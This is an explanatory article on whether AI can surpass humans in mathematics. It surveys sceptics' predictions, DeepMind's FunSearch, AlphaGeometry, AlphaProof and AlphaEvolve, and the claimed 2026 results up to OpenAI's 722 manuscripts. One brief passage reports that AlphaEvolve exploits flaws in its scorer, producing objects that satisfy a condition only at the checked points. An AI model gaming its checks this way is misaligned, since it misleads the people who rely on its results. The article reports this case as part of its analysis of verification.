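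| Lean training with a Guide, by Bailey and colleagues | formal proofs | 200 rounds, with a projected ceiling of 67.1% of the problems |

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) hypothesizes that the early stagnation occurs because language, unlike games, has no comparable way to verify a question. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) is consistent with this. It finds that problems that models write for themselves work remarkably well where a program can check the results. It also warns that models left in conversation with themselves drift towards the same few states whatever the topic.

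*SPIRAL* trained language models to play competitive games against a real opponent and found that the reasoning they learned carried over to mathematics. But the paper describes this training as selecting useful reasoning patterns from the pretrained model, which is close to what the sceptics say reinforcement learning does.

The missing-opponent argument has weakened somewhat since 2025, because researchers have found and at least partly fixed the causes of several early failures. So far, these fixes have raised small models' benchmark scores by only a few points. Nobody has shown a training loop that takes a model from ordinary competence to beyond the best humans, as self-play did in Go.

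### Most valuable work has no checker

Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". Having one model grade another might help, but only by a fixed amount. Ruthenis doubted that faster proof-checking would produce new paradigms even in mathematics, because no checker can easily verify a new paradigm.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, offers a counterexample in Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. The outline of his Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, lists it as an "existence proof" for work that no program can check. Ruthenis tried Deep Research and was impressed at first, but then decided that most of its output was "AI slop". Informed people can disagree this much because there is no agreed way to grade a report.

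*J-Zero* is a more systematic reply. A fixed judge can only teach a solver the distinctions it already makes, so once the solver satisfies the judge, learning stops. Chu and colleagues therefore keep training the judge on pairs of answers in which one ought to be better because of how the system produced it. In some pairs, the solver and the proposer answer the same question, and the solver's answer counts as better because only the solver has trained to answer well. In others, an answer assembled from solved sub-questions counts as better than one written in a single go. Training reduces

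−log σ(J(better) − J(worse)),

where J is the judge's score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This pushes the score of the supposedly better answer above the other's.

On three benchmarks of tasks without checkable answers, *J-Zero* beat the competing methods by an average of 8.0 points. This substantial gain counts against the idea that learned judges can give only a small, one-off benefit. But the judge was ready-made, so its original standard of quality came from outside the training loop. An answer assembled from parts can also be worse than a direct one, in which case the judge learns a mistake. This kind of judge also learns which answer people would probably prefer rather than which one is true.

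Bailey and colleagues suggest that perfect checking may be unnecessary, since people learn from problems they set themselves even though they sometimes misjudge their own answers. That is a fair point, but people also have colleagues and experiments to correct them.

### The space of ideas has no list of legal moves

Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. If a language model chooses from 100,000 pieces of text, there are 10^500 possible passages of 100 pieces. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the difference in difficulty and exaggerates it.

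The more serious worry is that search may not be able to reach as far in science as it does in Go. A comment on the LessWrong post *Planning in LLMs* points out that AlphaZero searches a perfect simulator and that Go consists entirely of the tree of possible games. In theory, a program can therefore become arbitrarily good at Go without any other information, but science has no such tree to search.

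Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who co-founded the company Unreasonable Labs, holds a version of this view. He told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net, and that more data and a larger network make the mesh finer but always leave holes. He thinks a trained model can recombine what it has stored but cannot produce truly new ideas by itself, because its weights are fixed. Human minds, he thinks, keep revising their own concepts. His company therefore combines language models with explicit symbolic reasoning.

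The system's demonstration does little to settle the matter. An engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system proposed layered scales like those of a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got an answer that, to their untrained eyes, looked similar. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades.

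The best reply to the argument from size is that Go was also far too large to search until a network learned which moves were promising. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author, describes something similar in mathematics. An AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomials, apparently by combining a learned intuition with extensive search. This answers the argument from size but not Cao's argument, because the AI was searching for an example of something mathematicians had already defined.

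### The objection to language models as such

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to using large language models (LLMs) as the foundation for reinforcement learning. Transformer quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He prefers systems that learn a "world model", an internal picture of how actions lead to consequences. His proposed design, JEPA, compresses what it observes and makes predictions in that compressed form rather than predicting the next word or pixel. This should leave out irrelevant detail.

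A good world model would also help with exploration, because a system could try actions in its own simulation before taking them. One such model let a robot move objects it had never seen. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to pursue the idea.

It is unclear whether language models already contain world models. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board, although its training data never included the board itself. In a later study, a model gave nearly flawless driving directions for New York, but its internal map was full of impossible routes.

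Transformer concedes there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, and calls the view that it will a hunch. The head of Odyssey, another company in the field, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI language model. LeCun's objection also has limited bearing on a leap, because even if he is right that language models will never match people in every area, they could still surpass every mathematician, much as AlphaZero surpassed every chess player without understanding anything else.

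### Readings of the 2026 results

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called it "Clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026), but advised people in the subtitle to read the fine print. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues found that the argument relies crucially on earlier mathematicians' ideas.

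Schneier and his co-author sort the year's results into counterexamples and known techniques applied where experts hadn't known or thought to use them. They think an expert in the right branch of number theory would probably have found the unit distance counterexample if they had looked for it, but no such expert had a reason to look. They have not yet seen an AI build a substantial new theory to solve a problem. They more or less agree that AI in 2026 draws on what is already there, but they don't regard this limit as permanent and guess that AI will manage the missing kind of creativity "sooner rather than later".

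### What the sceptics predicted

Marcus predicted in 2025 that by the end of the year no system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as correct. It also records some optimists who did badly, including one who gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

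In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. According to the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the prediction seemed to have clearly failed by the summer, but the case was more ambiguous on closer inspection.

The last column of this table gives each prediction's status as of early October 2026. Where no source has graded a prediction, the verdict is an inference from the evidence above.

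| Who, and when | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | the case for rival views will evaporate | end of 2025 | failed; the dispute continues |
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | AI will probably beat FrontierMath, a hard benchmark, but perhaps not for years | end of 2025 | too hedged to grade |
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | reports of AI innovating on its own will prove misleading or cherry-picked | no date | in trouble; mathematicians verified the unit distance result, though its selection remains open to question |
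| Ruthenis, March 2025 | longer reasoning won't "solve" mathematics | no date | open |
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | language models will be useful tools, not AGI | 2030s | not yet due |
| Marcus, 2025 | no system solves more than four of the bet's tasks | end of 2025 | held |
| Planned Obsolescence, January 2026 | no AI paper in a top mathematics journal | end of 2026 | in doubt |
| LeCun, before leaving Meta | scaling language models won't be enough for human-level AI | no date | open |

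Predictions that AI will fail at a particular task have gone wrong before. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* observes that later models quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed in early GPT models. Marcus granted that the answers had improved but denied that the underlying problem had gone away. He may be right, but his claim is hard to test if fixing the examples doesn't count against it.

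Ruthenis concedes that if AI solved mathematics, the consequences would be impossible to estimate and the rest of the post's predictions might no longer hold.

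## Mathematics from 2023 to 2025: language models joined to search and checkers

Between December 2023 and May 2025, Google DeepMind, the developer of AlphaZero, presented four systems that combined a language model with a search procedure and a checker. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve searched for mathematical objects better than any known. AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof worked on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only AlphaProof used reinforcement learning to find proofs. The other three used a model that stayed fixed during the search, so their results show how far a system can get by only checking and selecting the model's suggestions.

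### FunSearch and the cap set problem

On a 3×3 grid whose points have coordinates 0, 1 or 2, a cap set is a collection of points in which no three lie on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. Three different points lie on a line exactly when their first coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 and their second coordinates do too. For example, (0,0), (1,2) and (2,1) form a line because they add up to (3,3). The largest cap set on this grid has four points.

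The same question makes sense with *n* coordinates instead of two. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to *n* = 6, where the largest cap set has 112 points. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how FunSearch looked for larger ones:

1. The researchers write a program that starts with an empty set and goes through the points in order of priority. It adds each point unless that would complete a line with two points already in the set.
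2. A language model writes the missing part, a short function that gives every point its priority.
3. A scorer runs the program and counts the points in the finished set.
4. The system stores the function with its score. It then shows the model two of the better functions so far, the weaker one first, and asks for a further version.

Suppose the function gives every point the same priority and the program breaks ties in numerical order. On the 3×3 grid, the program accepts (0,0) and (0,1), rejects (0,2), accepts (1,0) and (1,1), and rejects everything else. The score is 4, the best possible. In eight dimensions, with the same function, the program accepts exactly the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, for a score of 2^8 = 256. Combining the best cap sets in six and two dimensions gives 112 × 4 = 448, and the record before FunSearch came from a more intricate combination of this kind.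 FunSearch found a function that scores 512.

FunSearch needed about a million suggestions from the model to get these results, and only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. To avoid getting stuck, it kept several separate populations of programs. Every four hours it deleted the worse half of the populations and restarted each one from a good program in a surviving population.

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows. If *c*ₙ is its size in *n* dimensions, the growth rate, called the capacity, is the smallest number that *c*ₙ^(1/*n*) never exceeds. The new set doesn't raise the lower bound on the capacity, because 512^(1/8) is about 2.18, while the old six-dimensional record gives 112^(1/6), or about 2.20. So FunSearch also searched for recipes that combine small cap sets into very large ones, and these raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read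 the winning program and noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically. When they restricted the search to recipes with this symmetry, the bound rose to 2.2202.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years. It is still small, closing about 0.4% of the gap to the best upper bound, 2.756. The earlier record also came from a computer search, so FunSearch didn't beat unaided humans. More interestingly, people learned something from the program and used it to get further. The language model probably understood little of the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard it as a source of varied, working code that occasionally contains a good idea.

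### AlphaGeometry

A geometry proof often depends on a point that the problem doesn't mention. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, one can add the midpoint of the third side and connect it to the opposite corner, which splits the triangle into two identical halves. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which combines a program called a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine uses fixed rules to deduce everything it can from the diagram. If that doesn't produce a proof, the language model suggests a new point and the engine tries again. The system follows up to 512 of the model's most promising suggestions in parallel.

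The model learned without human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting assumptions, had the engine deduce what it could from each, and traced every conclusion back to the assumptions it needed. When a proof needed a point that didn't appear in the conclusion, that point served as an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which contained added points. As in AlphaGo Zero, a machine generated the training examples, but the model only imitated them and did not learn from its own attempts to solve problems.

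AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems set since 2000, slightly fewer than an average gold medallist would. The best earlier program had solved 10. Trinh and colleagues found that their engine solved 14 by itself and 18 with hand-written rules for adding points.

Later work makes the language model's contribution look smaller. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) solved 21 of the 30 problems using only classical methods, and 27 by adding one of these methods to AlphaGeometry. More damagingly, *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random was enough to solve 25, and that a better set of hand-written rules solved 28. Differences between the deduction engines may explain some of this, so AlphaGeometry's model may still have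 been useful, but its score of 25 out of 30 is poor evidence of machine intuition.

AlphaGeometry2 soon replaced the original. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that the new version solved 84% of all olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the first version. The 54% is a share of all the problems, including those that the first version's language couldn't express, which the set of 30 left out. The gain came from a more expressive language, a stronger model, a new search method and an engine that ran 300 times faster.

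### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is the closest of the four to AlphaZero. It treats proof as the game described earlier, and its network estimates how many more tactics are needed to finish the proof from each position. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the details.

The network loses one point for every tactic it uses, so it learns to prefer short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proving, AlphaProof counts only the part with the longest proof. If two parts need three and five more tactics, it counts five, not eight. This encourages the system to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

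Hubert and colleagues collected about a million problems in ordinary language and had a language model translate them into roughly 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof to practise on. Many translations must have been wrong, but that hardly mattered, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof could practise proving or disproving.

Reinforcement learning steadily improved the system. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions didn't solve that many even with vastly more search. This is some evidence against the view that training only makes a system faster, although nobody can test unlimited search.

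For the hardest problems, a language model writes many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains further on these before returning to the original. The table shows the share of problems solved with different amounts of computing. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips, and the Putnam is an American contest for undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem | Past olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam problems |
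|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Between the top and bottom rows, computing grows 360,000-fold and the success rates roughly double. Even with the most computing, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the olympiad's combinatorics problems, which concern counting and arrangement, compared with 75.7% of the number theory problems.

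At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. AlphaProof's three included the hardest of the year, which only five contestants had solved. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its solutions, far longer than contestants get. Experts also translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a general language model proposed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Its score was the first by an AI system to reach medal level, according to Hubert and colleagues.

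### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) replaced FunSearch in May 2025. It kept the cycle of rewriting, scoring and selecting, but extended it from one short function to whole programs of hundreds of lines. Two general-purpose Gemini models, a fast one and a stronger one, suggest the changes. Thousands of suggestions are enough, whereas FunSearch needed millions. For many mathematical problems, each program is a search method rather than a direct construction. It starts from the best object found so far and has a fixed time, say 1,000 seconds, to improve it.

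The most famous result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers with four rows and four columns) using 48 multiplications. It works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though his method needs some extra additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

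Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be reused on blocks within blocks. The number of multiplications needed to multiply two *n*×*n* matrices then grows like *n*^2.7925 instead of *n*^2.8074. Matrices with 1,024 rows have five levels of blocks, so the method needs (48/49)^5, or about 90%, as many multiplications. This calculation ignores additions, so the practical saving could be smaller or nil.

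AlphaEvolve found the method with 48 multiplications by improving a search program rather than by trying out formulas. It started from a standard program that guesses the numbers in a method and adjusts them little by little until the method is almost correct. The language models rewrote this program, and the scorer recorded the fewest multiplications each version achieved and how often it reached that number from different random starts. The successful changes built up over 15 rewrites. They included adding random noise and pulling the numbers towards whole and half values so that rounding would give an exact method.

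Novikov and colleagues describe 48 multiplications as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. The qualification "in this setting" is needed because an earlier AI system had reached 47, but only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. Other known methods also use fewer than 49, but they don't work when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, note that somebody had announced a similar result before. They also improved AlphaEvolve's method with a change of coordinates that lets it use only ordinary fractions.

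Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20%, and fell short on the rest. Some of the improvements were tiny. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, for example, it lowered the bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

### The follow-up study of 67 problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Its four authors include Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, and Adam Zsolt Wagner, who had helped to build AlphaEvolve. The system matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. The paper includes every problem the team tried, even briefly, so it is better evidence of AlphaEvolve's success rate than a list of successes would be. Matching a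 known result doesn't necessarily reveal a limit of the system, since some of those results can't be improved.

One success concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction and which mathematicians try to make as small as possible. In a three-dimensional space whose coordinates are remainders after division by a prime *p*, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The two leading terms were already known, so the improvement lies in the smallest part of the formula. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works, and AlphaProof turned that proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians had to check it themselves. That construction also resembled one in the literature, although nobody had shown AlphaEvolve the paper.

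A related problem about Nikodym sets in the plane shows more clearly how much people contributed. On its own, AlphaEvolve found sets that saved only a small number of points, roughly in proportion to *q* log *q*, where *q* is the number of possible values of each coordinate. The researchers then told it that a saving of about *q*^1.5 was possible, without saying how. It immediately began to find sets with savings of that order, but nobody knows what hint to give for an open problem.

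Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert in the particular problem. They usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), however, describes experts who spent many months working out how to state their goals so that the system would find valid solutions. Part of the difficulty is that AlphaEvolve exploits mistakes in the scorer. If a scorer checks a condition only at selected points, the system may find an object that meets the condition at those points but violates it in between.

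The mathematicians also learned from AlphaEvolve. Its construction of Nikodym sets in three dimensions was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse easily, so the mathematicians simplified it by hand. This led them to a better result than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best, and their result became a separate paper by Tao.

No single system has replaced AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a freely available program of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 tests. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Tao says in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that mathematicians can now quickly test a suspected inequality for counterexamples, which improves their intuition and helps them find rigorous proofs.

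### Which systems learned from experience

The four systems divide the jobs of AlphaZero's search and network differently.

| System | What did the work of AlphaZero's search | What learned from experience | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | rewriting programs and keeping the best | only the stock of programs | the scorer, the fixed part of the program, the symmetry |
| AlphaGeometry | the symbolic engine and parallel trials of new points | nothing during a search; the model had imitated machine-made proofs | deduction rules and translated problems |
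| AlphaProof | a tree search over tactics | the network, by reinforcement learning | human proofs, a million problems, Lean versions of the contest problems |
| AlphaEvolve | rewriting programs, plus the searches those programs run | only the stock of programs | the scorer, a starting program, expert hints |

AlphaProof therefore best meets the criterion that gains come from the system's own trial and error. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also work by trial and error, but they keep what they find in a stock of programs for that one problem, and the language model is no better at the next. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve improves with a stronger language model, but that improvement comes from whoever trained the model.

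These results fit poorly with the forecast that reinforcement learning will produce a leap. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve set new records without training their models on the task. AlphaProof did train its model on the task, but its best-known achievement was solving contest problems whose answers people already knew.

### Gold medals in ordinary language

At the 2025 olympiad, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think and a model from OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard, as Georgiev and colleagues mention. These were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Experts no longer had to translate the problems into Lean, but without Lean's guarantee, somebody had to read the proofs to check whether they were right. Progress was so fast that the AlphaProof paper by Hubert and colleagues, published that November, still describes the olympiad as out of reach for such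 models.

The result weakened the case that a language model needs a formal checker while it works on a problem. It didn't show that language models were better than the best humans, since about one in twelve olympiad contestants wins gold.

In research, however, Georgiev and colleagues saw limits to what AlphaEvolve could do. In November 2025 they thought it excelled at results already within reach of existing mathematics, which nobody had found because working out the right combination of standard ideas took too much time and effort. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight, and suggested calling inequalities it fails on "AlphaEvolve-hard."

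Hubert and colleagues identified theory building as a limit of AlphaProof. Contest problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematicians keep adding new ones, which AlphaProof had no way to do. They wrote that it was still an open question how to give a machine a sense of which mathematics is interesting or beautiful.

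## Mathematics in 2026: from Erdős problems to hundreds of claimed proofs

At the 2025 olympiad, language models solved problems whose answers the organisers already knew. In 2026 they began to answer open questions, and by October OpenAI was publishing hundreds of these answers. In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the best-known open problem in mathematics.

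A claim like these can be in four states. It may only have been asserted. Lean may have accepted a proof. Someone independent may have confirmed that the statement Lean checked is the one mathematicians asked about. And experts may understand why the result is true. These states don't come in a fixed order. Experts came to understand the year's first famous result by reading it, while Lean accepted the Riemann proof before anyone had properly explained it.

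### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems from unpublished research. Each problem's contributor already has a proof that has never appeared online, so no model can have read it. In February 2026 the organisers posted ten problems and gave anyone a week to try any system on them. They didn't verify whether people had helped the systems and left the judging to an informal discussion, so this first batch produced no reliable score.

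*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter second round, which called for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a human proof of at most eight pages. In April the contributors tried their problems on several strong public models, with a half-hour limit. Two problems dropped out because they followed quickly from published work, and none of the models solved any of the remaining ten.

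The organisers then ran four systems themselves. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the others were "harnesses" from academic teams, which are programs that organise the work of public models. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions much as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written which. (A technical fault had cost one system an answer.)

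Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. This counts the best result from four systems on each problem, so it isn't any single system's score. On two more problems, the best attempt might have worked after substantial human repair. No system made real progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

The referees often complained that a solution handled the routine parts in meticulous detail and then rushed the hardest step, sometimes by claiming that it followed from "standard arguments". Such a proof can easily look better than it is, which matters for the many unrefereed papers that came later in the year.

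First Proof is good evidence that public models could do short pieces of real research mathematics by June. It can't show whether they could do what people cannot, since people had already solved every problem. Abouzaid and colleagues tested only proofs because they had no way to measure whether a system can come up with interesting conjectures or definitions. The project has taken unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, though contributors had to promise not to work for AI companies during the test.

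### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. The result OpenAI announced in May answers that question.

On a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. Every pair involves two points, so there are about 2*n* pairs. Erdős saw that one can do better with the same grid by choosing a longer distance and then shrinking everything until that distance becomes 1. Take √65. Since

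65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7²,

one can travel a distance of √65 by going 1 across and 8 up, or 7 across and 4 down, and so on. There are 16 such steps in all. On a large grid, that gives about 8*n* pairs.

The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by another prime of this type, 17, gives 1,105 and doubles the number of steps to 32. But the grid has to be wide compared with the distance, so each new prime also requires more points, and the primes get larger: 29, 37, 41. The best one can get from a square grid is roughly

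n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where *c* is a constant. The extra part of the exponent, c/log log n, shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, although extremely slowly.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, was a constant times n^(4/3). OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0 and arbitrarily large *n*, some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs.

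The improvement comes from replacing the grid by a richer system of numbers. One can treat a grid point as a complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. In this system the prime 5 splits into two factors, (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). The factors have the same length, so dividing one by the other gives a number of length exactly 1:

(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5.

Adding this number to a point moves it by one unit. For each prime that splits, either factor can go on top, so each one doubles the number of steps. The square grid is limited because it runs out of small primes.

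Algebraic number theory studies larger systems, called number fields, formed by adding the roots of other equations to the ordinary fractions. Each field has a degree, *d*, which is 2 for the system just described. In a suitable field of degree *d*, a single small prime can split into *d* factors that form *d*/2 pairs, and each pair offers its own choice. So a few small primes give a number of steps that grows exponentially with *d*, without the need for larger and larger primes.

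These numbers lie in a space of *d* dimensions, but each can also be plotted as a point in the plane. The fields used in the construction allow *d*/2 ways of plotting them, and the chosen steps have length 1 in all of them. The construction takes all the numbers that stay within a fixed distance of zero in every plot. Most steps from one of these numbers lead to another in the set. Any one of the plots then gives a finite set of points in the plane with a great many unit distances.

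Several things could spoil this. The number of points also grows exponentially with *d*, and some combinations of factors don't correspond to an actual number. The construction therefore needs an endless sequence of fields in which the same small primes keep splitting and a quantity called the discriminant, which measures how thinly the numbers are spread, doesn't grow too quickly. A theory that goes back to a 1964 theorem by Golod and Shafarevich provides such sequences. If the set then has B^d points and, after all the losses, A^d steps from a typical point, the number of steps per point is

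n^δ, with δ = log A / log B.

With the made-up values A = 2 and B = 1,000, for example, δ would be about 0.1. Importantly, δ no longer shrinks as the set grows.

Alon, Bloom and their co-authors could follow the proof, explain it and trace its debt to earlier mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers that build on it, including one that disproves another famous conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. The unit distance result is therefore about as secure as a new mathematical result can be after a few months. Much less is known about how the proof was produced, beyond OpenAI's account that it found the proof while evaluating an unreleased model.

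### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. A map's Jacobian determinant is a formula that describes how much the map stretches areas near each point. In this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has another polynomial map that undoes it.

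The AI-found counterexample of July 2026, which Schneier and his co-author attributed to intuition combined with search, is unusual among the year's results because it is so easy to check. One multiplies out the determinant to see that it is constant, then finds two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse, polynomial or otherwise. A standard algebra program can do the calculation, so neither Lean nor long refereeing is necessary.

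### August: ten results with Lean proofs

In August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model at the time. They include new upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space and a construction of "non-sofic" groups, which group theorists had been seeking without knowing whether any existed. The model also solved three problems from Erdős's list. It found the arguments, people used it to turn those arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each result.

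A Lean file can compile without proving anything interesting, for instance if a programmer writes "sorry" in place of a missing proof or adds an unproved assumption as an axiom. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on a company blog, the ten main files contain no such gaps and rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. OpenAI also listed the twelve main statements with their locations to help mathematicians compare them with the original problems, but somebody still has to make that comparison.

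*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the Xena blog of Kevin Buzzard, a formalization expert at Imperial College London, shows how comparing a Lean statement with the intended theorem can fail. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Suppose someone enters this in Lean for all natural numbers. The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this error at once, but for more specialised problems, a reader may have to read thousands of lines of definitions just to understand the statement.

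Lean was also becoming practical for much longer arguments. In early September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. By November, the company could do the translation in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Buzzard ran out of memory when he first tried to compile the code, and he declined to comment on its correctness until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

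### September: Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth forever. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that the answer was no, because its agents had found a flow in which a vortex intensifies until the equations break down after a finite time.

OpenAI used a large group of agents working together. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the result took about 88 hours to find and another 17 to write and check in Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said the problem had "apparently" been solved and that the proof needed review.

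Then a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean code with the paper and found that they contain different arguments. Hansen still thinks the code accurately represents a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs. If both are right, the answer to the Millennium question is correct, but the Lean check doesn't verify the proof people have been reading since September.

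### October: 722 manuscripts

In September, OpenAI said that a model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 "families". A family contains a main result and sometimes alternative proofs or consequences, so there are considerably fewer discoveries than manuscripts.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an unnamed internal frontier model, which the company had given roughly 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes two exceptions: a result on the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem in geometry. People also edited the zeta paper to make it more readable.

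OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single agent, which outsiders can't confirm. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advises treating such claims as unverified until people can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI released shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families. Accounts of the prompts differ; Engadget reports that OpenAI published none.

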